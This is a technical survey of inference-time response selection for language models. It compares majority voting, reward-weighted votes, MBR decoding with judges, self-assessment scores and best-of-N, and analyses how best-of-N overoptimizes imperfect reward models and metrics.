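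The exponential weights are not arbitrary. Reinforcement learning on a reward usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, start from a known result about the best possible outcome of such training, in which the probability of a response is proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Samples from the original model, weighted by $e^{r/\lambda}$, therefore give a rough estimate of what the trained model would write. A reward-weighted vote is approximately the vote that the model would hold after ideal training on that reward model.

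Weighting votes can also make a reward model useful when it is too weak to pick responses alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested several reward models trained in different ways. Two of them failed to beat a majority vote when they picked single responses, but beat it when their scores were used to weight the votes. Weighting was not enough for FsfairX, whose result rose from 62.6% to 72.8% but stayed 2 points below the unweighted majority vote.

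Self-assessment can be used to filter responses before a reward-weighted vote. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, voting among only the 16 responses with the lowest entropy scored 61.7% on AIME 2025, 68.3% on AIME 2026 and 39.2% on HMMT 2025, compared with 60.8%, 68.3% and 36.7% without the filter. The filter also raised the programming score by 1.5 points and lowered the GPQA Diamond score by 1.1.

### What more samples add

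Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that coverage keeps rising long after voting and reward models have levelled off.

Estimating coverage for smaller numbers of samples doesn't require sampling again. If $C$ of $N$ samples are right, the chance that a random subset of $k$ includes a right one is

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With two right responses out of ten, a subset of five includes at least one 78% of the time. Averaging this over the questions gives a smooth curve, which Brown and colleagues found often follows

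$$\text{coverage} \approx e^{a k^b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and task. If coverage is 50% with one sample and $b = -0.5$, it is 93% with 100 samples and 99.3% with 10,000. The growth can be dramatic for weak models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by any standard, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one try and had 57% coverage with 10,000, some of it surely luck.

The newer results look similar. For Qwen3-4B, raising the number of samples from 8 to 128 increased coverage across seven benchmarks, weighted by benchmark size, from 58.1% to 73.2%. Accuracy barely changed, going from 40.6% to 40.8% with the entropy score and from 39.4% to 39.0% with a vote. Most of the extra right answers were on questions where wrong answers far outnumbered them.

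Some individual results changed more than the average. Voting on AIME 2025 rose from 56.1% to 60.0%, and the entropy score on HMMT 2025 rose from 33.8% to 40.0%.

Best-of-N with a reward model can get worse with more samples. Singh and Chowdhury increased the number of samples from 24 to 512 on MATH-500. The accuracy of best-of-N with ArmoRM fell from 71.0% to 69.8%, while a plain vote rose from 74.8% to 77.4% and a reward-weighted vote from 74.2% to 77.8%. The fall is only six questions out of 500, but best-of-N gained nothing from 21 times as many samples. At 512 samples, the reward-weighted vote beat the plain one by just two questions.

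### Programs that cannot be counted

Voting on raw text does little to help choose among programs. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, it scored 19.0% on LiveCodeBench, almost the same as a random sample. The entropy score was the best of the four selectors at 22.0%, but it recovered only 3 of the 16 points between a random sample and coverage.

The experiment didn't fairly test what voting or reward models can do for code, because it didn't hold a vote on the programs' outputs and its reward model was trained on mathematics. A reward model trained on code could do much better. Still, the result shows that self-assessment is a reasonable choice when no suitable reward model is available and running the programs is impractical.

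If good tests are available, none of these selectors is needed. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs reported in real software projects, Brown and colleagues found that an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. At 2024 prices, five attempts per bug with that model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for a total of \$10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for \$51.

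Those figures count a bug as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests, so they measure coverage. An engineer with a new bug often doesn't yet have a test that separates a right fix from a wrong one, and would then need a selector to choose among the attempts.

### Rescues and regressions

Overall accuracy can't tell a cautious selector from a reckless one. A method that corrects ten wrong votes and spoils eight right ones has the same net effect as one that corrects two and spoils none. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, count the two separately. A rescue replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and a regression does the opposite. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions among $N$ cases, accuracy changes by

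$$\Delta A = \frac{R - D}{N}$$

One study tested three open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on 150 recent competition problems, with 16 samples for each vote. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and coverage, the share of cases where at least one sample was right, was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases (confidence interval 32% to 56%).

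That figure limits every selector, including reward models, which Ma and Zhang did not test in their main comparison. A perfect reward model could have gained 9.3 points here but would have left more than half of the wrong votes uncorrected.

Further improvement requires generating new answers. Ma and Zhang generated eight more attempts per question and replaced the majority answer only if at least $k$ of the eight agreed on a different answer. They tried three sources of new attempts: more reasoning from the same model, programs that the model wrote to compute the answer, and reasoning from another model.

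More reasoning from the same model helped very little, adding 0.7 points at $k = 5$ and never changing an answer at $k = 7$. When the vote was wrong, no answer got five votes among the new attempts in 60% of cases, and the new attempts repeated the mistake in another 31%.

Running programs worked better. At $k = 5$ there were 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. The stricter rule, $k = 6$, produced nearly as many rescues (2.59) and no regressions. Requiring unanimity cut the gain to 1.7 points, mostly because too few of the programs ran successfully. Even at $k = 6$ the gain is only a few problems, and regressions could still occur beyond the 150 questions tested.

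Help from a stronger model produced the most rescues, 9.04 per 100 cases at $k = 5$, but the weaker model's vote may not be worth keeping. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 69.6% alone and about 83.6% with Qwen3-30B as its helper. A vote among Qwen3-30B's eight responses alone scored 84.0%.

Ma and Zhang also tried judging the existing candidates, in earlier tests with a different set of rules. The original model checked each of the five leading answers four times, and overrode the vote only if it rejected the majority answer all four times and accepted one alternative all four times. This gained 0.1 points. Letting a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, choose among DeepSeek-R1-8B's candidates gained 4.9 points on one set of questions and lost 1.1 on another. A stronger judge is more likely to spot a right answer that lost the vote, but results on two sets of questions don't establish how often it will.

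## Chat and instruction following, where answers cannot be counted

Suppose a user asks for a short, kind message declining a friend's wedding invitation. Thirty sampled messages will all differ, and none will be simply right or wrong. One may be warm but too long, and another may be short but cold. Majority voting doesn't apply because there is no final answer to extract. The closest equivalent to coverage is the score a grader would give the best sample.

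Choosing one chat response means weighing qualities such as warmth and brevity against each other. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) points out that reward models remove the need to specify this tradeoff, because they learn a single overall notion of "goodness" from people's choices. Without a reward model, that notion has to come from somewhere else. Two options are assuming that whatever most samples have in common is good and giving an LLM judge a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

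Measuring success is also harder. Most studies use AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, both scored by a language model. AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn prompts, and the scorer compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The result is a win rate, which version 2.0 can adjust for response length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and the scorer usually rates each response from 1 to 10.

### MBR decoding with a judge

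Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, sampled 30 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.3 from five Llama chat models. They used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to choose the response that agreed best with the others, and tested several measures of agreement. The most important was Prometheus-2-7B, a small open model trained to grade text. It reads the prompt, a rubric, a response and, optionally, a reference answer, then writes an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. For MBR decoding, Prometheus scored each response against each of the other 29 as a reference, while for best-of-N it scored each response once, without a reference.

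GPT-4o scored the results. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last two columns show the average gain over greedy decoding on each benchmark.

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | AlpacaEval gain | MT-Bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 14.4 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | – | – |
| Beam search | 14.8 | 18.2 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 42.4 | −0.50 | −0.09 |
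| Longest response | 10.5 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 40.4 | −3.51 | −0.04 |
| Best-of-N, Prometheus | 16.4 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 44.3 | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| MBR, ROUGE | 16.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 43.7 | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| MBR, BERTScore | 16.2 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 44.0 | 1.50 | 0.08 |
| MBR, SFR-Embedder | 12.1 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 42.8 | −1.42 | 0.03 |
| MBR, Prometheus | 17.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 46.0 | 3.62 | 0.28 |

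MBR with Prometheus had the highest win rate for every model. Prometheus, the judge, has only 7 billion parameters, yet it raised the win rates of both 70-billion-parameter models by more than 3 points. The improvement was largest on writing tasks and smaller on mathematics and code. For Llama-2-70B, the improvement levelled off at about 20 candidates. Higher temperatures helped at first, but results fell quickly above 1.0 as the candidates got worse.

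ROUGE and BERTScore helped a little, though neither takes the prompt into account. Results with embeddings depended on the embedding model. In a further test on Llama-2 7B and 70B, Nomic embeddings raised scores by 1.6 points, while NVEmbed embeddings lowered them by 0.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that embedding models learn to detect broad differences between texts and miss finer ones between similar responses.

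But greedy decoding is a weak baseline. On the same two Llama-2 models, sampling one response from only the most likely tokens that together hold half the probability beat greedy decoding by 1.5 points. MBR with ROUGE needed 30 responses to gain 1.85 points. Prometheus gained 3.35, so a better baseline would explain a much smaller share of its gain.

Universal self-consistency (USC) also raised win rates, but by less than MBR with Prometheus. Wu and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.1 because thirty long responses don't fit in one prompt for the older models. The 8B model's win rate was 34.2% with greedy decoding, 37.3% with USC and 40.2% with MBR and Prometheus. For the 70B model, the rates were 42.1%, 43.7% and 45.8%. On average, USC improved on greedy decoding by 2.35 points and MBR by 4.85. The two methods differed in more than how they compared the responses, because Wu and colleagues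 prompted the USC model to consider only consistency and ignore quality, whereas Prometheus graded quality as well as agreement.

### Does the reference help, or the averaging?

Wu and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparison with five more judges. The table gives the average gain over greedy decoding across the five Llama models.

| Judge | Best-of-N, no reference | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.13 | 0.28 |
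| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7B | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.41 |

MBR did better with every judge, and the paper offers two explanations. One is that judges grade more accurately when they have a reference. Earlier studies found this, even for GPT-4, but with references written by people. Here the reference is another sample, which may have the same faults as the response being graded, although the prompt for the two Llama judges described it as the best possible answer from a human expert.

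The other explanation is that averaging cancels some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose two responses differ in quality by 0.3 points, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the chance of ranking the pair correctly rises from about 58% with one score per response to about 87% with an average of 29. Averaging also breaks ties for first place, which are common when 30 responses are scored on a five-point scale.

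The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each response got one grade in best-of-N and 29 in MBR. Averaging 29 grades given without a reference would be a fairer comparison, but it wouldn't fully settle the question. Selecting by ROUGE, which uses no judge, also improved the responses, so similarity to the other samples seems to help by itself.

### The reward model comes out slightly ahead

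The result that matters most for replacing a reward model is in an appendix to the paper, where Wu and colleagues scored the same kind of candidate sets with Starling-RM-7B, a reward model from 2023. Best-of-N with Starling gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.28 for MBR with Prometheus. Starling did better on three of the five Llama models and worse on the other two.

They suggest that Starling may suit chat better, since it scores much higher than Prometheus on the chat part of RewardBench. It also gives continuous scores, so it can separate responses that Prometheus would rate equally. Whatever the reason, the result shows that a good enough scorer doesn't need a reference. Starling also takes far less computation, since it needs 30 scores per prompt, while MBR needs 870 judgements, each with a written explanation.

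MBR beat Starling when the judge was larger, with gains of 0.39 and 0.41 for the two largest Prometheus and Llama judges. But using a 70-billion-parameter judge to avoid running a 7-billion-parameter reward model makes little sense unless the judge also wrote the responses. Two entries in the results come from Llama-3 models judging their own responses.

| MT-Bench score | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
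|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 7.54 | 8.29 |
| Own judge, best-of-N | 7.60 | 8.35 |
| Own judge, MBR | 7.80 | 8.52 |
| Starling, best-of-N | 7.88 | 8.46 |

With MBR, both models scored within 0.1 points of the reward model without outside help. On 80 conversations, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The reward model is also old, and current ones would be harder to match.

### Length, layout and vocabulary

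A judge that favored long or tidy responses could produce such gains, so Wu and colleagues checked which responses it selected. MBR with Prometheus chose responses somewhat longer than those from greedy decoding or best-of-N, but much shorter than the longest available. Always choosing the longest response lowered the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 3.51 points, so length alone can't explain the gain.

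The next table covers layout and vocabulary in responses from the two Llama-3 models. Vocabulary variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and the reading grade estimates the years of schooling a reader needs.

| | Greedy | Best-of-N | MBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list only | 14.2% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Numbered list only | 29.1% | 29.8% | 30.1% |
| Both kinds of list | 26.4% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
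| No list | 30.2% | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Vocabulary variety | 0.514 | 0.520 | 0.521 |
| Reading grade | 12.13 | 12.40 | 12.24 |

MBR chose more responses with lists, but the differences are small. At a temperature of 0.3, the 30 candidates are probably much alike, which limits how much any selector could change the style of the chosen response. These measures also don't cover other preferences a judge might have, such as a liking for confident or flattering language.

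### Prompts that allow several kinds of response

Similarity-based selection picks the response closest on average to all the others. Besides tending to favour bland responses, this can produce a poor compromise when a chat prompt allows several quite different kinds of response.

Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give an example in which a customer's router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt asks a support agent to write either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six candidates, two are repair steps, three are emails and one combines both kinds. Ordinary MBR picks the combined response, the only one that breaks the instruction.

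For example, suppose two responses of the same kind have a similarity of 0.6, while an email and a set of repair steps have a similarity of 0.1. A response that mixes the two might have a similarity of 0.45 to every other response.

| Candidate | Average similarity | Average after counting anything below 0.5 as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair steps | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Email | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Mixture | 0.45 | 0 |

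The last column is one of three remedies that they propose. The cut-off stops responses of a different kind from affecting the result, so an email wins. The second remedy groups the responses by kind and runs MBR only within the largest group. The third multiplies each similarity by a measure of how alike the two responses are in kind:

$$u_{\text{new}}(y, y') = u(y, y') \cdot \cos\big(\phi(y), \phi(y')\big)$$

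Here $\phi$ is an embedding model trained to recognize features such as emotion or layout, and the cosine is close to 1 when two responses share them.

Eikema and colleagues measured how often the problem arises by building 3,000 sets of responses that deliberately mixed several kinds, such as a single sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table. They checked whether the response MBR selected from the whole set was also the one it selected when comparing only responses of that kind. The two selections matched in 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT. The grouping and embedding remedies raised these figures by about 28 to 39 percentage points. Real samples from one model are usually less varied than these sets, so the problem is probably less common in practice.

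They then tested the remedies on ordinary prompts, with 30 samples from OLMo 2 13B, which is newer than most of the models in the Llama experiments. Prometheus compared the selected responses with responses from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval and with responses from GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

| Win rate | Ordinary MBR | Cut-off | Grouping | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
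| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The 13.7-point gain from the cut-off amounts to only 11 prompts out of 80, and the same method lost about a point on conversations with several turns. If the remedies worked for the stated reason, they should have helped most on prompts with the most varied responses. Eikema and colleagues checked this and found no clear trend.

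### A model judging its own chat responses

The best direct comparison of self-judging with reward models on chat comes from the JETTS benchmark, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Each prompt has ten responses, one from greedy decoding and nine sampled at a temperature of 1. They tested ten trained judges, three reward models, and an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompted to act as a judge. In some cases, the Llama model had also written the responses it judged.

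It did so in two ways, by rating each response from 1 to 5 and by comparing all 45 pairs of responses in both orders. In the comparisons, a response got one point for winning in both orders and half a point if the verdict changed with the order.

The table gives results for responses from Llama-3.1-8B. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compared them with its own responses. On IFEval, a program checked whether they followed instructions such as a minimum word count. Skywork is a family of reward models, and SFR-Judge-70B is a large model trained to judge.

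| Selector | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random response | 26.8% | 25.1% | 66–68% |
| Greedy response | 27.3% | 25.3% | 72.8% |
| Itself, separate ratings | 27.4% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Itself, in pairs | 32.0% | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| Skywork, 8B | 36.1% | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| Skywork, 27B | 39.0% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| SFR-Judge-70B, in pairs | 40.5% | 37.2% | 74.7% |
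| Best of the ten | 55.1% | 52.6% | 87.8% |

Rating each response separately barely helped on AlpacaEval, partly because the judges gave top marks to many responses at once. Comparing responses in pairs gained 4.7 points over greedy decoding. The larger Skywork reward model gained 11.7 points, and the smaller one, which is the same size as Llama, gained 8.8. The reward models also needed only ten scores per prompt, instead of 90 comparisons.

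Every selector looked less effective on IFEval. Llama's own choices were better than a random response but worse than the greedy one, even though the greedy response was among the candidates. Even the best reward model only matched greedy decoding. Sampling at temperature 1 seems to make the model break explicit instructions more often, so a selector has to make up for that loss before it can improve on greedy decoding.

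The choice of baseline matters in the other direction too. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the strongest model in the AlpacaEval test, greedy decoding won 52.0% of comparisons and a random response won 56.8%. Using Llama-3.1-8B to choose between responses in pairs won 58.7%, which is 6.7 points above greedy decoding but only 1.9 above a random pick. Choosing with the larger Skywork model won 62.6%, so selection can still help a stronger model if the scorer is good enough.

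JETTS is harder for small judges than RewardBench, where they look nearly as accurate as large ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this difference to style. RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can often succeed by recognizing the better model's formatting. JETTS compares responses from the same model, which have fewer such clues. The judges also focused on style in their written critiques and sometimes praised a response with real mistakes because it was easy to follow.

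All these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model should judge its own work better, but the differences between its responses will also be subtler. The 2025 results don't show which effect is larger.

### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

A model's written scores may understate how well it can judge responses. *IPO* (2025) compared three ways of having GPT-4o-mini identify the better of two chat responses. Its accuracy was 62.6% with written scores, 77.6% with yes-or-no verdicts, and 83.7% with the probabilities behind those verdicts. However, picking one of two responses is a different task from choosing among many samples from the same model.

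A more ambitious idea is to take the reward from the probabilities of the response itself. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Suppose good writers choose a text $y$ after a prompt $x$ with probability

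$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(x, y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of that choice and $\alpha$ controls how strictly they prefer the best one. A model that has learned to predict what they write has then also learned something about $Q^*$.

Scoring responses by the model's own probabilities assumes that common choices are good ones, which causes problems in open-ended writing. If the reward for each token is its log-probability, the highest-scoring response is the most probable one, and in machine translation the most probable output was often empty. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls the resulting preference for predictable text a triviality bias.

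For example, take two ten-token sentences. In a stock phrase, every token has a probability of 0.9, so the total reward is about −1.1. In a more specific sentence, eight tokens have that probability and two have a probability of 0.05, so the total is about −6.8. The two unlikely tokens may be the only useful ones, yet they are why the second sentence gets a lower reward. The proposed correction compares a general model with one further trained on good writing of the relevant kind, so it needs examples of such writing. It is also meant for training a model, not for choosing among finished responses.

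Self-certainty might avoid some of this, because it doesn't depend on the probability of the token drawn. Kang and colleagues describe it as effective for open-ended generation, but the open-ended task they tested was programming. Results on chat benchmarks are hard to find. Self-certainty could favour heavily formatted responses, because certainty tends to be higher on punctuation and formatting than on words.

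*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* also aims at open-ended tasks, and reports gains of up to 26.5% on difficult clinical questions. The gains come from guiding the model as it writes, by mixing its ordinary logits with those it computes when the prompt includes an expert rubric, rather than from selecting responses by entropy. The paper's claim that consensus methods fail in open-ended settings is true of voting on exact answers but not of all consensus methods, since USC and MBR decoding both improved chat responses in the Llama experiments.

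### Judges scoring what judges selected

In most of these experiments, one language model selected the responses and another scored them. If both are biased toward the same irrelevant features, the score will rise without any benefit to the user. The two models can be directly connected. For example, Prometheus learned to grade from examples written by GPT-4, and GPT-4o then scored the responses Prometheus selected.

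Wu and colleagues checked for this by comparing their judges' MBR scores with GPT-4o's scores for the same responses. The rank correlations were only 0.05 to 0.14, and they concluded that the judges were unlikely to be strongly biased towards GPT-4o's preferences. But a weak correlation can still produce a gain when there are many candidates. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 30 is about two standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.12, GPT-4o would score the selected response about a quarter of a standard deviation above average. The correlation doesn't show whether that gain comes from better quality or from preferences the judges share with GPT-4o.

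An automatic scorer can also be wrong even when it shares nothing with the selector. In the OLMo experiment, Prometheus rated responses from a 13-billion-parameter open model above those of GPT-4o on 76% to 90% of single-turn prompts. GPT-4o is much stronger, so those win rates are hard to trust. Eikema and colleagues warn that such judges may favour longer or more elaborate responses.

Human ratings would be stronger evidence, but there are few. Wu and colleagues asked four volunteers to compare responses from Llama-2-70B, with 60 prompts for each comparison. The volunteers preferred MBR's choice to the greedy response 18 times, preferred the greedy response 10 times and rated the other 32 pairs equal. For best-of-N with Prometheus, the counts were 13, 11 and 36. The direction agrees with GPT-4o's scores, but if the volunteers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would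 occur about 18% of the time.

Wu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to prefer the response with the highest MBR score in each set to the one with the lowest. After three rounds, its AlpacaEval win rate with greedy decoding had risen from 8.2% to 15.3%, higher than the 13.6% that the original model reached with MBR. Volunteers preferred the trained model's response 28 times and the original's 6 times, with 26 ties. A model trained on best-of-N choices instead had 20 wins, 7 losses and 33 ties against the original. The MBR-trained model's responses also grew longer with every round, and the volunteers' ratings were not corrected for length.

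## Whether these selectors can be exploited as reward models are

Best-of-N can be exploited because it searches for the highest score, which in a large set often belongs to an overrated response. MBR decoding with a learned metric, self-certainty, self-grading and probes also search for extremes, so they can fail for the same reason. Majority voting doesn't.

### When more samples lower quality

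Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, and used the smaller ones to select responses. As the number of samples grew, the large model's score for the selected responses rose at first, but it later fell for the weaker selectors.

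In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used the same design with 12,600 responses per prompt and reward models of only 44 million parameters. In some runs quality rose and then fell, and in others selecting by the reward model lowered quality from the start. They compared this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

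A few overrated responses are enough to cause it. Suppose a reward model ranks 98% of a model's responses perfectly, with true quality rising evenly from 0 to 0.98. The remaining 2% are worthless, but they have some feature that gives them the highest scores.

| Samples | Average percentile of the top score | Chance of returning a worthless response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.48 |
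| 7 | 87.5 | 13% | 0.74 |
| 16 | 94 | 28% | 0.67 |
| 64 | 98.5 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 256 | 99.6 | 99% | 0.01 |

Quality peaks at seven samples, although the score keeps rising.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as $N$ grows. They state it for any bounded measure of true quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose a response is good if its score is between the 40th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good response 67% of the time with three samples, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000, so quality changes direction twice. The theorem needs a further condition, such as true quality changing direction at most once as the score rises. In practice, quality often falls at moderate $N$, but not always.

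How far quality falls depends on the reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used four reward models to choose among 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the gain in accuracy over a single sample. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
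| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then dropped below that of a single sample. The three larger reward models still helped at 8,192 samples, which is far more than most systems draw. Exploitation is therefore mainly a problem with weak or badly matched reward models.

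### The N-fold limit

No selector can make a response much more likely than the model already made it. If the model gives response $y$ with probability $p$, a selector can return $y$ only when it is among the $N$ samples, so

$$P(\text{return } y) \;\le\; 1 - (1-p)^N \;\le\; Np$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity to analyse best-of-N. The argument doesn't depend on how the selector chooses, so it also covers voting, MBR decoding, self-grading and probes, but not methods that write a new response from the samples.

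The limit also applies to a whole class of responses. If one response in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the selector, then with 64 samples, at most 6.2% of selected responses can contain it. With 1,000 samples, the limit rises to 63%.

The limit bounds how much a score can overrate the selected responses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the score's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary responses. Selection raises the probability of any response at most $N$-fold, so the mean squared error on the selected responses is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. The score therefore overrates them by at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$ on average. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.1 with four samples and 0.4 with 64.

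Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N's regret, the shortfall in true quality from a chosen target, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

for true quality between 0 and 1, once $N$ is large enough. Here $C$ is larger when the target's responses are rarer under the model. The left-hand term shrinks with $N$ because a larger set is more likely to contain a good response. The right-hand term grows because a larger set is also more likely to contain an overrated one. They also construct cases in which the regret really does grow roughly as $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, so a cleverer proof couldn't remove that term.

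Their definition of a reward model includes scores derived from the generating model itself. Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty or P(True) therefore has the same guarantee and the same risk as choosing with a reward model of equal error. The source of the score matters only because it affects how large the errors are and where they occur.

Best-of-N also moves away from the original model slowly. Researchers measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is zero if selection changes nothing. A formula in wide use gives it as

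$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 3.2 for 64 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami and colleagues show that this is only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely responses, for example, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality under best-of-N follows roughly $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. By the usual formula, going from 64 to 1,000 samples raises $d$ only from 1.8 to 2.4. A developer can therefore draw many more samples than planned before a moderately good reward model does serious harm.

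### What each score rewards at its extreme

Voting selects the most common answer instead of the highest-scoring response, so a rare answer becomes less likely to win as $N$ grows. In the example with worthless responses, best-of-256 returns a worthless response 99% of the time. Even if those responses all gave the same answer, a vote among 256 samples would practically never choose it over an answer with 60% probability.

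Extra votes can still lower accuracy, but not below the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Weighting the votes by reward or certainty removes some of this protection against extremes, and removes more as the weights become more unequal.

MBR decoding is partly a vote and partly a search. Suppose the utility of candidate $h$ against sample $y$ is the true similarity $s(h, y)$ plus a bonus $b(h)$ for something the metric likes about the candidate itself, such as fluent wording. The average over the samples is

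$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(h, y_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s(h, y_j) + b(h)$$

Averaging cancels random errors in the comparisons, but not a bonus that the metric gives a candidate in every comparison. A larger set of candidates is also more likely to include one with an unusually large bonus. Voting is safe from this because exact matching gives no bonus, but a metric trained on human ratings can give many such bonuses.

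### Wrong numbers and fluent mistranslations

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR to find out what the COMET metric overrates. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations between English and German and selected one with each of several utilities. In one source sentence, a musician left a band in 1970. MBR with COMET chose a translation with the year 1980, even though most samples had the right year.

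They then checked every number in the selected translations. The figures below show the share of numbers that were wrong, not counting harmless differences such as "15" for "fifteen".

| Utility | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

Changing a number in a good translation lowered the MBR score computed with the 2020 version by 0.04 on average, while changing a name lowered it by 0.07 and changing an ordinary noun by 0.23. A wrong year therefore lowers a candidate's score very little, and slightly better wording elsewhere can make up for it.

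Poor pseudo-references explain only part of this. When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the samples with two human translations, the penalties grew to 0.07, 0.12 and 0.36, but the penalty for changed numbers was still the smallest. They also retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples of wrong numbers and names. The translations it chose then had fewer such errors, but still more wrong numbers than those chosen with BLEU, so the extra examples did not fully fix this known blind spot. There may be others that nobody has looked for.

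*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested a stronger translator, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 128 samples per sentence and 14 language pairs. The table shows how several metrics scored the translations that MBR selected with different utilities. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the rest.

| Selected with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | chrF | BLEU |
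|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | **0.66** | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | **89.9** | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | **87.4** | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | **58.6** | 25.8 |

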